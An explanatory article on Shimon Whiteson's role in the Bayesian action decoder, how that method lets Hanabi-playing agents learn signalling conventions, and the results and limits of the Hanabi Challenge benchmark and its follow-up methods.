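# Shimon Whiteson, the Bayesian action decoder and the Hanabi challenge

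## The game of Hanabi and Whiteson's part in the research

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players share one score and can tell each other about their cards only through a small supply of restricted hints. AI researchers use the game to study how agents (programs that act on what they observe) can work together when each lacks information that the others have.

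Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, wrote *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) with seven co-authors. The paper introduced the Bayesian action decoder (BAD), a learning method that set the record for two-player Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), published in the same period, made the game a standard test for AI. Whiteson is not among its fifteen authors. The two author lists are easy to confuse because all of his BAD co-authors except Matthew Botvinick also wrote the challenge paper (Jakob Foerster, Francis Song, Edward Hughes, Neil Burch, Iain Dunning and Michael Bowling), which includes BAD's scores.

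### Whiteson's background and role

Whiteson received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, spent eight years at the University of Amsterdam and joined Oxford in 2015, according to his biography on the website of his laboratory, WhiRL. He works on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, and on imitation learning, with applications in robotics and video games. Waymo, the driverless-car company, bought his spin-out Latent Logic in 2019. In December 2025, Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* introduced him as an Oxford professor and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK.

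Whiteson seems to have had a supervisor's role in BAD. Foerster and Song share first authorship, and Whiteson is the only one of the eight authors whom the paper does not connect with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. BAD is also a chapter of Foerster's (2018) Oxford thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which he thanks Whiteson as his adviser and credits Song with believing in BAD "long before it started being a real thing". This evidence does not establish who had which idea, but it gives no reason to treat BAD as mainly Whiteson's invention.

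Whiteson wrote on his Oxford Sparks page, *Shimon Whiteson*, that he wants to design and evaluate algorithms that let computers acquire intelligent behaviour. On the University of Oxford's page *Showing articles associated with Shimon Whiteson*, he said AI's main risk is that the rich and powerful will monopolise it and deepen existing inequalities. The show notes for his long interview on the podcast TalkRL list his other work on cooperating agents, including the training method QMIX and a set of tasks in the video game StarCraft, but not Hanabi.

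### The rules, and why hints run short

Bellemare recounts in *A Cooperative Benchmark* that Hanabi, designed by Antoine Bauza, won the 2013 Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card on the stacks, so a perfect game is worth 25. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four in a larger game.

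On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank to one teammate and points out every matching card in that teammate's hand. This uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after someone draws the final card. Under the published rules a team that loses its third life scores zero, although much of the earlier research counted the cards it had already played.

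A hint's grounded information is what it reveals by the rules of the game alone, whatever the player's reason for giving it. Bard and colleagues show how little of this information a team can share. When the deck runs out in a two-player game, the players still hold ten cards and can usefully play at most two of them (one each), so at least eight go unused. Subtracting those eight and the 25 playable cards from the deck of 50 leaves 17 that the team can usefully discard for hint tokens. With the eight starting tokens and four from completed stacks (the fifth stack ends the game), the team can give at most 29 hints. The same calculation gives a maximum of 25 hints for three players and 22 for five.

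Identifying a card takes two facts, its colour and its rank, so identifying 25 cards takes 50 facts. This count does not strictly prove that grounded hints are insufficient, because one hint can cover several cards and a player does not always need both facts. When no stack has been started, for example, knowing that a card is a 1 is enough to play it. But teams regain hint tokens only as the game goes on, and the most informative hint is often not the one the team needs at that moment. Good teams get the remaining information from implicit communication, which is what a player conveys by choosing one action over another.

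### The finesse

Experienced players use a tactic called the finesse, which Bard and colleagues explain with a four-player position. The green and white stacks are at 1 and the yellow stack is at 2, while red and blue are empty. Both green 2s are in the discard pile. Player 0 is about to move, followed by Players 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 holds a red 1 and Player 2 holds a red 2, and neither can see their own card.

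1. Player 0 points to Player 2's red 2 and says that it is a 2. By the rules alone this is nearly useless, since nobody can play a red 2 before the red 1.
2. Player 2 will look for a reason behind the hint. The only 2 that currently fits on the table is the white one, so Player 2 will conclude that the card is the white 2 and get ready to play it.
3. Player 1 moves first, sees that the card is red, and foresees a mistake that would cost a life. Player 0 must have foreseen it too. The hint makes sense only if Player 1 holds the red 1 and is expected to rescue the play.
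4. Player 1 plays an unidentified card, the one drawn most recently. It is the red 1. Player 2 then plays the 2, which now fits.

The team has played two cards using one token. If Player 1 had misunderstood, the team would have lost a life and one of its two red 2s.

The tactic depends on theory of mind, which means reasoning about what others believe and intend in order to explain or predict what they do. Player 0 has to predict what Player 1 will conclude from a false belief that Player 2 is about to form. Player 1 can use that reasoning to conclude "I hold the red 1", but not to work out which of four face-down cards to play. The team needs a convention for that, a shared rule for interpreting actions, such as "the card in question is the newest one". Conventions can be far more arbitrary. A team could agree that a red hint means "play your newest card", whatever its colour, and the rule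 would work as long as everyone followed it.

Bard and colleagues argue that theory of mind is central to how people learn Hanabi. They observe that beginners hint at playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards that they can only partly identify. This observation is informal, and they concede that the effect is hard to quantify. How theory of mind improves cooperation more generally is an open question, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*.

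### Partners, known and unknown

Researchers treat Hanabi as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No player sees the full state of the game. Each agent has its own partial view and chooses actions by a policy, a rule that depends only on what that agent has observed and done so far. All agents receive the same reward, and the aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. "Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" uses a version in which agents may train together and share information freely, but must act separately once the game begins. Training together also lets each agent know its partners' policies exactly, a large advantage that a player joining a group of strangers does not have.

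In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy (one from which neither side gains by departing alone) guarantees a certain result against any opponent. Hanabi has no such safety net. Suppose that one team reads a red hint as "play your newest card" and another reads it as "discard your newest card". Each team may do very well, yet a player moved from one to the other will misread every red hint. A score therefore means little until one knows who the partners were, and researchers use four terms to keep the cases apart:

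- Self-play is training or testing a team whose members all follow policies learned together.
- Cross-play is testing agents together that were trained separately, for instance in two runs of the same algorithm.
- Ad hoc team play is playing with unknown partners after little or no chance to observe them. Bard and colleagues propose letting the agent study ten games that its future partners played among themselves.
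- Zero-shot coordination is coordinating at first meeting with an independently trained partner, with no prior agreement about the particular game. Cross-play scores are a natural way to measure it.

An agent can score highly in self-play and still fail in the other three. In a talk abstract, the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster Seminar* (2022), Foerster warned that policies from self-play may adopt arbitrary conventions. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) still named Hanabi as a game where trained agents visibly struggle with unfamiliar collaborators.

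The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* describes cooperative AI as the study of how to build agents that can understand and communicate with others, make commitments and negotiate, and of how machine learning can help groups of people and machines cooperate. Hanabi covers the part of this field where everyone has the same goal and the danger is failing to cooperate anyway, which the Foundation's *New Report* calls miscoordination.

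### Learning to communicate, 2016

Three years before BAD appeared at a conference, Whiteson, Foerster, Yannis Assael and Nando de Freitas wrote two papers on agents that invent their own signals.

The earlier paper, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), used two prison riddles. In the hats riddle, prisoners stand in a line, each wearing a red or a blue hat and seeing only the hats in front. Starting from the back, each must name the colour of their own hat, and everyone hears the answers. The best plan is for the prisoner at the back to say "blue" if the number of blue hats ahead is even and "red" if it is odd. That prisoner may well be wrong, but each of the others can work out their own colour from the answers they have heard and the hats they can see.

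The agents shared a single neural network with a memory, which estimated the future reward of each possible answer. With ten prisoners they came close to the best possible score. Foerster said in the University of Oxford news article *AI solves a version of the 100 hat riddle* that the agents had discovered the known optimal strategy. De Freitas and Assael also comment in the article, but Whiteson does not. Foerster's claim fits the figures only for short lines of prisoners. Agreement with the odd-or-even plan was 100% for three and five prisoners, 79.6% for eight, and between 50% and 53% for twelve or more, which is about the rate expected by chance.

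In the later paper, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave each agent a dedicated channel for sending a short message alongside its ordinary action. Teammates could see the message, but it did not directly affect the environment or the reward. The paper compared two ways of learning to use the channel.

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats the message as one more action to learn by trial and error. A useful message earns no reward unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, so the sender learns to stop sending it. Receivers, in turn, gain nothing by attending to senders whose messages aren't useful.

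Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) avoids this problem by connecting the agents' networks during training. The sender passes on a real number instead of a discrete symbol. When the receiver makes an error, the training algorithm traces it back through the channel and computes how the sender should have changed the number to reduce the error. Noise added to the channel pushed the numbers into two well-separated clusters, so each could be rounded to 0 or 1 after training with little loss.

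The gain was large on the harder tasks. In one, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's, with only four usable one-bit messages in each direction. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and reached the best possible performance, while RIAL failed to learn. In the other riddle, where prisoners can signal only with a light switch, both methods solved the three-prisoner version. With four prisoners, RIAL agents that did not share a network did no better than agents that could not communicate.

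DIAL works because its messages do nothing except carry information. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Nothing else in the environment depends on them, so a trainer can replace a bit with a real number. Hanabi has no such channel, and every message is also a move: a hint uses up a token, a discard gives up a card, and a play can lose a life. A player can't make a fraction of a move, so a trainer can't make the same replacement. Foerster and colleagues give this as a reason for developing BAD, and add that DIAL's approach leaves out reasoning about what others believe, which matters in how people learn to communicate. The first objection is stronger, because DIAL found efficient codes without that reasoning but cannot run without a cheap-talk channel.

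The hats riddle is closer to Hanabi, because a prisoner's answer is both a guess and a signal. But that kind of trial and error works less well in a longer game. As Bard and colleagues point out, a signal's value depends on the team's other signals, so an agent that varies one action at a time will misjudge the alternatives. If a team uses red hints to mean "play your newest card" and one member tries a red hint in a new sense, the partner plays the newest card anyway and perhaps loses a life. The experiment looks like a mistake, even if the new code would work better once both players had adopted it. BAD addresses this by having every player work out what each move reveals, given the acting player's known policy.

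## How the Bayesian action decoder works and what it achieved

In Hanabi, what a move reveals depends on what the player believed when making it. Players choose moves based on their beliefs about the cards, about their partner's beliefs, about what their partner thinks they believe, and so on without end. An agent can model these layers one by one, but Foerster and colleagues point out that this is often computationally intractable. BAD avoids the problem by having every player reason from the information they all share.

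### The public belief and the coordinator

The public belief is the probability distribution over hidden cards computed from public information alone. In Hanabi, this information is what an onlooker who couldn't see any hands would know: the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens, and every hint and move so far. All players apply the same procedure to the same information, so they reach the same distribution and don't have to guess each other's.

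An agent that acted on the public belief alone would play badly because it would ignore what it privately sees, which in a two-player game is its partner's entire hand. BAD's solution comes from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied teams of controllers, such as those in a sensor network, that share some readings and have others of their own. They imagined a coordinator who sees only the shared readings and gives each controller a "prescription", which lists an action for every private reading the controller might have. Each controller then takes the action listed for its actual reading, so the team uses its private information even though the coordinator never sees it.

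A small example in the paper shows the saving. Two controllers each see one shared signal and one private signal, then choose between two actions. Every signal has two possible values. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so a brute-force search has to evaluate 256 pairs. A coordinator who knows the shared signal compares only 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of that signal, or 32 in total, and finds the same best result.

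An actual game needs no real coordinator. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that each player can carry an identical copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same public observations, so they issue the same prescriptions.

### How BAD takes a turn

Foerster and colleagues call the coordinator the public agent and a prescription a partial policy, meaning a rule fixing which action the acting player takes for each thing it might privately see. A turn in two-player Hanabi goes like this:

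1. The public agent picks a partial policy, using the public belief and the state of the table.
2. The acting player looks at the partner's hand and takes the action that the partial policy assigns to it.
3. Both players know the partial policy and see the action. They discard every hand for which the policy would have chosen a different action, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.
4. The result is the new public belief, from which the next turn starts.

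Foerster and colleagues call this process the public belief MDP. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a single decision-maker who sees the current state, acts and receives a reward. Here the state consists of the public belief and the visible table, each action is a partial policy, and the reward is the expected score over the hands that the public belief allows. This turns a problem with two players who each see only part of the game into one with a single decision-maker who sees the whole state, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The public agent also needs no special reward for communicating, because a partial policy that separates useful cards from useless ones makes the public belief more precise, and the team scores more on later turns.

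The third step is an application of Bayes' rule. Write B(h) for the probability that the partner holds hand h, π for the partial policy and u for the action that the acting player took. The updated probability is

P(h | u) = B(h) × 1[π(h) = u] ÷ Σ B(h′) × 1[π(h′) = u]

where the sum runs over all possible hands h′. The term in brackets equals 1 if the partial policy assigns action u to that hand, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying by it removes the hands that don't fit, and dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

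For example, suppose the partner's newest card is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and a red hint is always legal because the partner also holds an older red card. If the partial policy assigns "hint red" to A and B and something else to C and D, a red hint eliminates C and D and leaves A and B at 1/2 each. If the partial policy assigns "hint red" to all four cards, the same hint leaves each at 1/4, and the partner learns nothing about the newest card. What the partner learns from the hint therefore depends on the actions the player would have taken if the partner had held different cards. Foerster and colleagues call these counterfactual actions.

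### Why exploration and communication conflict

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions that its current policy doesn't favor to find better ones. It usually does this by choosing a random action some of the time. In Hanabi, this makes a player's actions less informative to its teammates.

Suppose the player in the first version of the example chooses at random among three actions on 20% of turns. The player now hints red with probability 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.867, if the card is A or B, and with probability 0.2/3, or about 0.067, if it is C or D. After a red hint, A and B each have a probability of about 0.464, and C and D each have about 0.036. Without the randomness, the hint carried one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. With it, the hint carries about 0.63 bits, a loss of more than a third.

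Hu and Foerster (2019) derive the general case in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showing that random exploration mixes some of the old, unfiltered belief into the new one. If the player acts entirely at random, the belief does not change. An agent in training therefore needs some randomness to discover a good code, but it can benefit from the code only if its actions are predictable.

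BAD resolves the conflict by randomising over partial policies instead of single actions. The public agent draws a partial policy at random, and both players know which one it drew because they share a random seed, a starting number for their random number generators, before the game. The team in the example might draw "hint red for A and B" once and "hint red for A and C" another time. This lets the team experiment while the partner can still decode each red hint exactly. The shared draw also changes how hints are given and interpreted at the same time, which an agent cannot do by varying its own actions one at a time.

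### Fitting the method to Hanabi

Two-player Hanabi has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, far too many for BAD to update its beliefs exactly, so it approximates them. Poker programs such as DeepStack use similar beliefs about hidden cards, but can update them exactly because poker has few enough possibilities to enumerate.

There are even more partial policies than hands. A player may see any of more than six million ordered hands of five cards, and has up to 20 actions (five plays, five discards and ten hints). BAD makes this manageable by drawing the action for each possible hand separately. A neural network takes the public state and one hand, and returns a probability for each action. Once the seed is fixed, this gives one action per hand. The players can compute any entry in the partial policy when they need it, so they never have to write out the whole policy.

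BAD stores its belief as a separate probability distribution for each card position, a simplification known as factorising. This treats the cards as nearly independent and loses some of what a move reveals. Suppose a hint means "exactly one of your two newest cards is playable". BAD can record that each card has a 1/2 probability of being playable, but multiplying these probabilities gives a 1/4 chance that both are playable and a 1/4 chance that neither is, though the hint ruled out both possibilities. BAD partly accounts for another kind of dependence, which exists because the deck has a limited number of copies of each card. For each position, it subtracts the copies that the other positions probably hold from the number still unseen, repeating this up to 100 times.

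To update these distributions after a move, BAD samples hands from the current belief and checks which ones would have made the partial policy choose the observed action. If most sampled hands with a white 2 in the newest position pass this test and few with a blue 4 do, the white 2 becomes more likely. BAD used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Some samples are impossible, such as a hand with two red 5s, so the training program drew five times as many as it needed and kept the first 3,000 legal ones. The final belief gives 1% weight to a simpler estimate based only on hints and card counts, which keeps the calculation stable.

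Sokota and colleagues used six card games small enough for a computer to solve by brute force. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each choice, solved all six when they ran it on the exact public belief MDP, but they report that BAD cannot solve at least one of them. BAD's failure therefore seems to come from its approximations, not from the public belief. Their own method, CAPI, searches over partial policies more carefully. It found the best possible policy in 30 of 32 runs of a trading game that five other methods never solved, but it cannot handle a game as large as Hanabi.

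### A two-step test

Foerster and colleagues first tried an exact version of BAD on a game with two moves. Each player receives one of two cards and sees only their own. Player 1 chooses one of three actions. Player 2 sees that action and then chooses an action too. The payoff depends on both cards and both actions. If both players always choose the second action, they get 8 points without communicating. They can get 10 points on every deal only if Player 1 uses the choice of action to signal their card.

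BAD clearly beat an ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts a network to make rewarded actions more likely. A variant of BAD that also reinforced the counterfactual actions did only slightly better. Hu and Foerster put BAD's average at around 9.5 points and matched it with simple Q-learners that treated each other as part of the environment. BAD therefore improves on policy gradients in this game, but the results don't show that agents need an explicit belief to learn such a small code.

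### The Hanabi scores

In two-player Hanabi, BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. Foerster and colleagues compared it with two hand-written programs, SmartBot and FireFlower, and with two learning agents of their own. Both learning agents used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to interpret past moves. V0-LSTM received a basic estimate of each card based on the hints and card counts, and V1-LSTM received a version that also accounted for how the cards constrain one another.

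| Agent | Training steps | Mean score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | none | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower | none | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| V0-LSTM | 20.2 billion | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| V1-LSTM | 21.1 billion | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 16.3 billion | 24.174 | 58.6% |

These scores count the cards a team had played before losing its third life. When failed games score zero, as the published rules require, the same BAD agent averages 23.917, against 22.99 for SmartBot and 22.56 for FireFlower, even though it had not trained for that rule. Its lead over FireFlower grows from 0.80 to 1.36 points, but its lead over SmartBot shrinks from 1.08 to 0.93.

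Foerster and colleagues also state that BAD surpassed the best published learning agents by "around 9 points". This is a poor measure of what BAD added, because it had little serious competition. Bard and colleagues knew of no earlier program that had learned Hanabi from experience given only the rules. A comparison with V1-LSTM, which had the same hints and card counts but no Bayesian update from the partner's moves, is more informative. BAD scored 0.255 points higher than V1-LSTM.

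A quarter of a point matters even with a maximum of 25, because it closes almost a quarter of the gap between V1-LSTM and a perfect average. BAD also played perfect games 11 percentage points more often. It used fewer training steps, and its network had no memory, so everything it carried over from past moves was in the public belief. But the scores are for the best agents. The researchers trained agents in populations of 30, in which weaker ones periodically copied stronger ones, then picked the best one over 10,000 games and tested it on 100,000 more. The result is a fair estimate of that agent's strength, but it doesn't show how often training produces one as good.

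BAD also needed a lot of training. Its 16.3 billion steps correspond to roughly 250 million games or more, since a winning game lasts at most 65 turns. Hu and Foerster add that BAD needs expert knowledge of how the game works to track its belief, which makes it harder to apply elsewhere. The Hanabi experiments covered only two players, and BAD's only other test was the small two-step game. Bard and colleagues therefore decline to call BAD a general advance, although they find its success suggestive.

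### The code BAD learned

Some of BAD's conventions are easy to recognise. A red or yellow hint meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played it on the next turn in over 80% of cases. This is a good use of a token because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. All the strongest agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours for this message, though not necessarily the same two. Responses to white and blue hints were less consistent, with the partner discarding the newest card on the next turn in over 25% of cases. BAD also sometimes tried to play a card that did not fit, apparently giving up a life to send information.

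Foerster and colleagues report that roughly 40% of BAD's information comes from conventions rather than grounded information. They base this on cross-entropy, which is lower when a belief puts more probability on the card actually there. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same result as 40% less uncertainty about the hands than grounded information leaves, which is a different quantity and closer to what they measured. If a player began with 4 bits of uncertainty about a card, grounded information might reduce it to 2 bits and conventions to 1.2. The remaining uncertainty would have fallen by 40%, but conventions would have supplied only 0.8 of the 2.8 bits learned, or 29%. Under either description, BAD's players learned a good deal from why a partner made a move, beyond what the rules alone revealed.

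David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, looked through some of the games and sent comments, which the paper reprints. He noticed that BAD could signal "play your newest card" by hinting red, hinting yellow or pointing at the card directly, and that it used this choice to pass on other information. The players were so quick to protect a partner's newest card if it was a 5 or the last copy of a useful card that almost any other move showed the partner it was neither. In one game, a discard revealed that a card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, which was of no immediate use. Wu thought this was the least human part of the code, but he found most of the hints sensible and explainable.

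Wu considered BAD very strong in the early game and called its conventions there "really quite beautiful" and more efficient than natural human ones. He also admired how it combined small clues about a card over many turns until only a few possibilities remained. He saw weaknesses when hint tokens ran low, because BAD seemed to discard too readily in order to regain them.

The clearest mistakes came near the end of games. In one game, both players knew which of their cards were playable and needed only to play them and wait for the last few. But one player gave a hint that moved the belief about a card away from the truth. The other then discarded a useful 4, which would have made a perfect score impossible if the remaining copy had been at the bottom of the deck. Wu, who had seen only a small sample of games, speculated that late mistakes lost so few points on average that training did little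 to discourage them. This is consistent with the scores, since an agent that averages over 24 points can still miss a perfect score in two games out of five.

### Does this amount to theory of mind?

Foerster and colleagues describe BAD's update as "closely related" to the theory of mind reasoning people use when they watch others act. To support this, they cite *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), which presents a Bayesian model of how people infer what someone else is thinking.

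In one of Baker and colleagues' scenarios, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck, goes round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no such truck was on campus that day. The model reached similar conclusions. It inferred both what the student wanted and what the student believed from the path, on the assumption that the student acted fairly efficiently.

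Like the observers in Baker and colleagues' work, BAD works backwards from an action to its hidden cause. The resemblance ends there, because BAD starts with nearly everything those observers had to infer. The partner's goal is given, since the team shares one score, and so is what the partner can see. Most importantly, BAD has the partner's policy, which specifies the exact action for each possible hand, so only the cards are unknown.

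Experienced human partners do much the same once they have agreed on conventions, and BAD had to invent its code before it could read it. But BAD needed billions of steps of joint training to find that code, while Bard and colleagues observe that human beginners start signalling playable cards in their first game, before any code exists.

The difference matters as soon as the assumption fails. In the four-card example, if the partner has learned elsewhere to hint red for C and D, and hints red because the card is C, BAD's update gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and rules out the true card. In practice, the 1% weight on the simpler estimate would leave C a small probability, but the belief would still strongly favor the wrong cards. If the partner takes an action that the partial policy assigns to no hand, every term in the formula's denominator is zero and the exact update is undefined.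 BAD does not treat a surprising move as evidence that the partner follows different rules.

Sharing one belief carries a further risk even among partners who trained together. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) point out in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that when a team infers a belief publicly, an error misleads every observer at once. Suppose two teammates each misread a third player 20% of the time, and the team loses a card only if both are wrong. With independent errors this happens 4% of the time, and with fully shared errors 20%. In Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi experiments, which did not include BAD, shared errors generally did more damage than independent ones when the team had more than one life. Two-player games hide most of this harm, because only one other player interprets each move, so no third player could have caught the mistake.

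## The Hanabi challenge and the first replies to it

BAD's players can interpret each other's actions only because they trained together. In "The Hanabi Challenge", Bard and colleagues proposed testing agents both with partners they had trained with and with partners they had not. Their argument starts with how useful an equilibrium is in different kinds of games.

An equilibrium policy protects a player in chess, Go or two-player poker because the equilibria of such a game are interchangeable. If a player follows one equilibrium and the opponent follows another, the expected result stays the same. Hanabi's equilibria are not interchangeable, so a player moved from one good team to another can fail.

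Some equilibria are also poor for everyone. In one, no player tries to signal, and every player reads nothing into the others' actions beyond what the rules establish. As with the RIAL agents, no player gains by changing strategy alone, so methods that improve each agent separately can get stuck there.

### The environment and the two challenges

The team released the Hanabi Learning Environment for anyone to use. The software deals the cards, enforces the rules and gives each agent its partial view of the game. Bellemare noted in his announcement that the name echoes the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used platform for testing agents on Atari video games. A turn takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so researchers can run very large numbers of games in little computing time.

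By default, the software lists everything that past hints have established about each card, including what they rule out. If a hint marks only the first card as red, the list also records that the other cards are not red. Bard and colleagues included the list because people find remembering hints a dull distraction, and because the game stays hard even when players don't have to remember them. Researchers who want to study memory can turn the list off.

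The goal of the self-play challenge is a team policy with the highest possible average score. One version limits training to 100 million turns, to reward methods that learn quickly, and the other sets no limit on training or computing power. Researchers are supposed to show the learning curves of all their runs, then test the best agent on at least 1,000 games.

In each trial of the ad hoc challenge, the agent studies ten games that the team played without it, then takes a random seat for a single game. The tester wipes the agent's memory before the next trial. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials with each team, using at least 100 different sets of sample games. In games with three or more players, copies of one agent fill all the other seats, because different teammates might fail to cooperate with each other through no fault of the agent being tested.

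The ten games matter because they show the partners coordinating properly. An agent that can work out the reasons for their moves has enough information to play with them, so the test focuses on that ability.

### Self-play results

Bard and colleagues compared BAD with two more conventional learning agents. Rainbow combines several improvements to Q-learning and trained for 100 million turns. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) has a memory and trained for 20 billion turns, which took up to 100 years of processor time spread over many machines. The other four programs in the table follow handwritten rules. The figures are mean scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets, and a failed game counts as zero.

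| Agent | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
| FireFlower (hand-coded) | 22.56 (52.6%) | not tested |
| HatBot (hand-coded) | not tested | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat (hand-coded) | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |
| Rainbow | 20.64 (2.5%) | 15.26 (0%) |
| ACHA | 22.73 (15.1%) | 16.80 (0%) |
| BAD | 23.92 (58.6%) | not tested |

The learning agents were competitive in two-player games, where BAD scored highest. In five-player games, ACHA finished eight points behind the best hand-coded program. More experience was not enough to close the gap, as ACHA trained on 200 times as much as Rainbow and scored only 1.5 points more. ACHA's results also depended heavily on luck. In 50 separate two-player runs with the same settings, about a third of the agents stopped improving below 15 points.

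The strongest five-player programs use a code like the one in the hats riddle. HatBot, the simpler example, uses one hint to recommend an action to each of four teammates. Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, so HatBot numbers these eight recommendations from 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint (colour or rank, to any of four teammates), and each stands for one of those numbers. Suppose the right recommendations for the four teammates are 3, 5, 0 and 6. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 8, so the player gives the hint that stands for 6. The first teammate sees the other three teammates' hands and works out their recommendations as 5, 0 and 6. These add up to 11, which leaves a remainder of 3. Subtracting 3 from 6 gives the first teammate's own recommendation, 3. The other three work out theirs in the same way.

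This complicates the claim that Hanabi tests theory of mind. WTFWThat uses a related code and gets a perfect score in nine games out of ten, yet its players only need to agree on some arithmetic and never have to infer what a partner was thinking. A high self-play score shows that a team has an efficient code, but testing whether a player can work out a code it was not given requires unfamiliar partners.

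### The ad hoc results

For the ad hoc test, Bard and colleagues took the ten best agents from the 50 two-player ACHA runs. They added only one Rainbow agent because all the Rainbow runs they examined had learned nearly the same conventions. They then had each agent play with every other agent.

Each agent averaged between 20.5 and 22.8 points when paired with a copy of itself. The 55 mixed pairs averaged between 0 and 3.43, with an overall mean of about 1. One agent averaged 20.70 with its copy but no more than 0.10 with any other agent. Four-player teams of one agent and three copies of another sometimes did somewhat better, but none averaged above 7.3.

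The agents' codes help explain the collapse. One ACHA agent gave colour hints to mean the partner could discard the fourth card. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. A partner who confuses these codes loses lives quickly.

Neither ACHA nor Rainbow could use the ten sample games, so Bard and colleagues measured only whether codes from separate training runs happened to match, not how well an agent could adapt to a partner. James Goodman's program, which won both tracks of a 2018 Hanabi competition, had already tried to identify its partners in the mixed-team track by estimating which of a known set of policies each was following. That approach works when the partner's policy is in the set or close to one that is, but nobody had shown that it would work with codes as arbitrary as ACHA's.

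The tests of mixed pairs also leave out BAD and the hand-coded programs. Bard and colleagues tried a few games between ACHA and SmartBot, but SmartBot crashed every time because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules treat as impossible. Even with simple fixes, the pair scored zero.

Under the scoring rule, a pair that plays 15 cards correctly and then loses its third life gets zero, the same as a pair that fails in the opening turns. An average near zero therefore shows that a pair was unreliable, but not how well its members understood each other's play.

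There is no human score to compare with these figures. Bard and colleagues explain that recruiting enough players is hard, that players tire, and that people at the table also read eye movements and hesitation. Online records are biased because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible. The paper's remark that experienced human teams are stronger than the hand-coded programs is therefore based on reputation. Six years later, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released the first open collection of human games, about 3,000 of them, in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

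The benchmark is also narrow in a way that better data would not fix. All players share one score, so nobody has a reason to mislead a partner, hold out for a larger share or doubt a partner's motives, and the rules forbid false hints. An agent could therefore master both challenges and still be unable to negotiate.

### The simplified action decoder

Hu and Foerster answered the self-play challenge with the simplified action decoder (SAD). Like BAD, it keeps random exploration from obscuring what a move reveals, but it needs no explicit public belief. Instead, it has the agents share information during training.

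On each turn during training, a SAD agent picks two actions. The greedy action is the one it currently rates highest. The executed action is usually the same, but is sometimes random so that the agent keeps exploring. Only the executed action affects the game, but the partner sees both.

In the earlier four-card example, the player hints red if the partner's newest card is A or B, but acts at random on 20% of turns. Suppose the card is A and the player randomly discards. The partner sees the discard but also receives the greedy action, "hint red", as an extra input, so it can still narrow the card down to A or B, at 1/2 each. Bayes' rule is applied to the greedy action instead of the executed one, so exploration no longer adds uncertainty to the inference. After training, the agent stops exploring, so the two actions are always the same and the partner no longer needs the extra input.

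SAD doesn't calculate that formula. Its network has a memory and learns which features of past moves are useful, so it doesn't need the thousands of hands that BAD samples. Hu and Foerster also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts facts about its own hidden cards, such as whether they are playable.

In two-player games, the best of 13 SAD agents averaged 24.01 points, or 24.08 with the prediction task. Both beat BAD's 23.92, but BAD still got a perfect score slightly more often. Hu and Foerster suggest this is because BAD trained under the more lenient scoring, which penalizes risks less.

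The greedy action contributed little to the two-player record, though. An ordinary Q-learner with the same network and training set-up reached 23.97, so most of the improvement on Rainbow's 20.64 came from adding a memory, training on billions of turns and other standard techniques. The greedy action made more difference in larger teams, although its effect with three players was not significant. With five players, it raised the average over 13 runs from 21.18 to 22.06, and the best agent reached 23.01, six points above ACHA.

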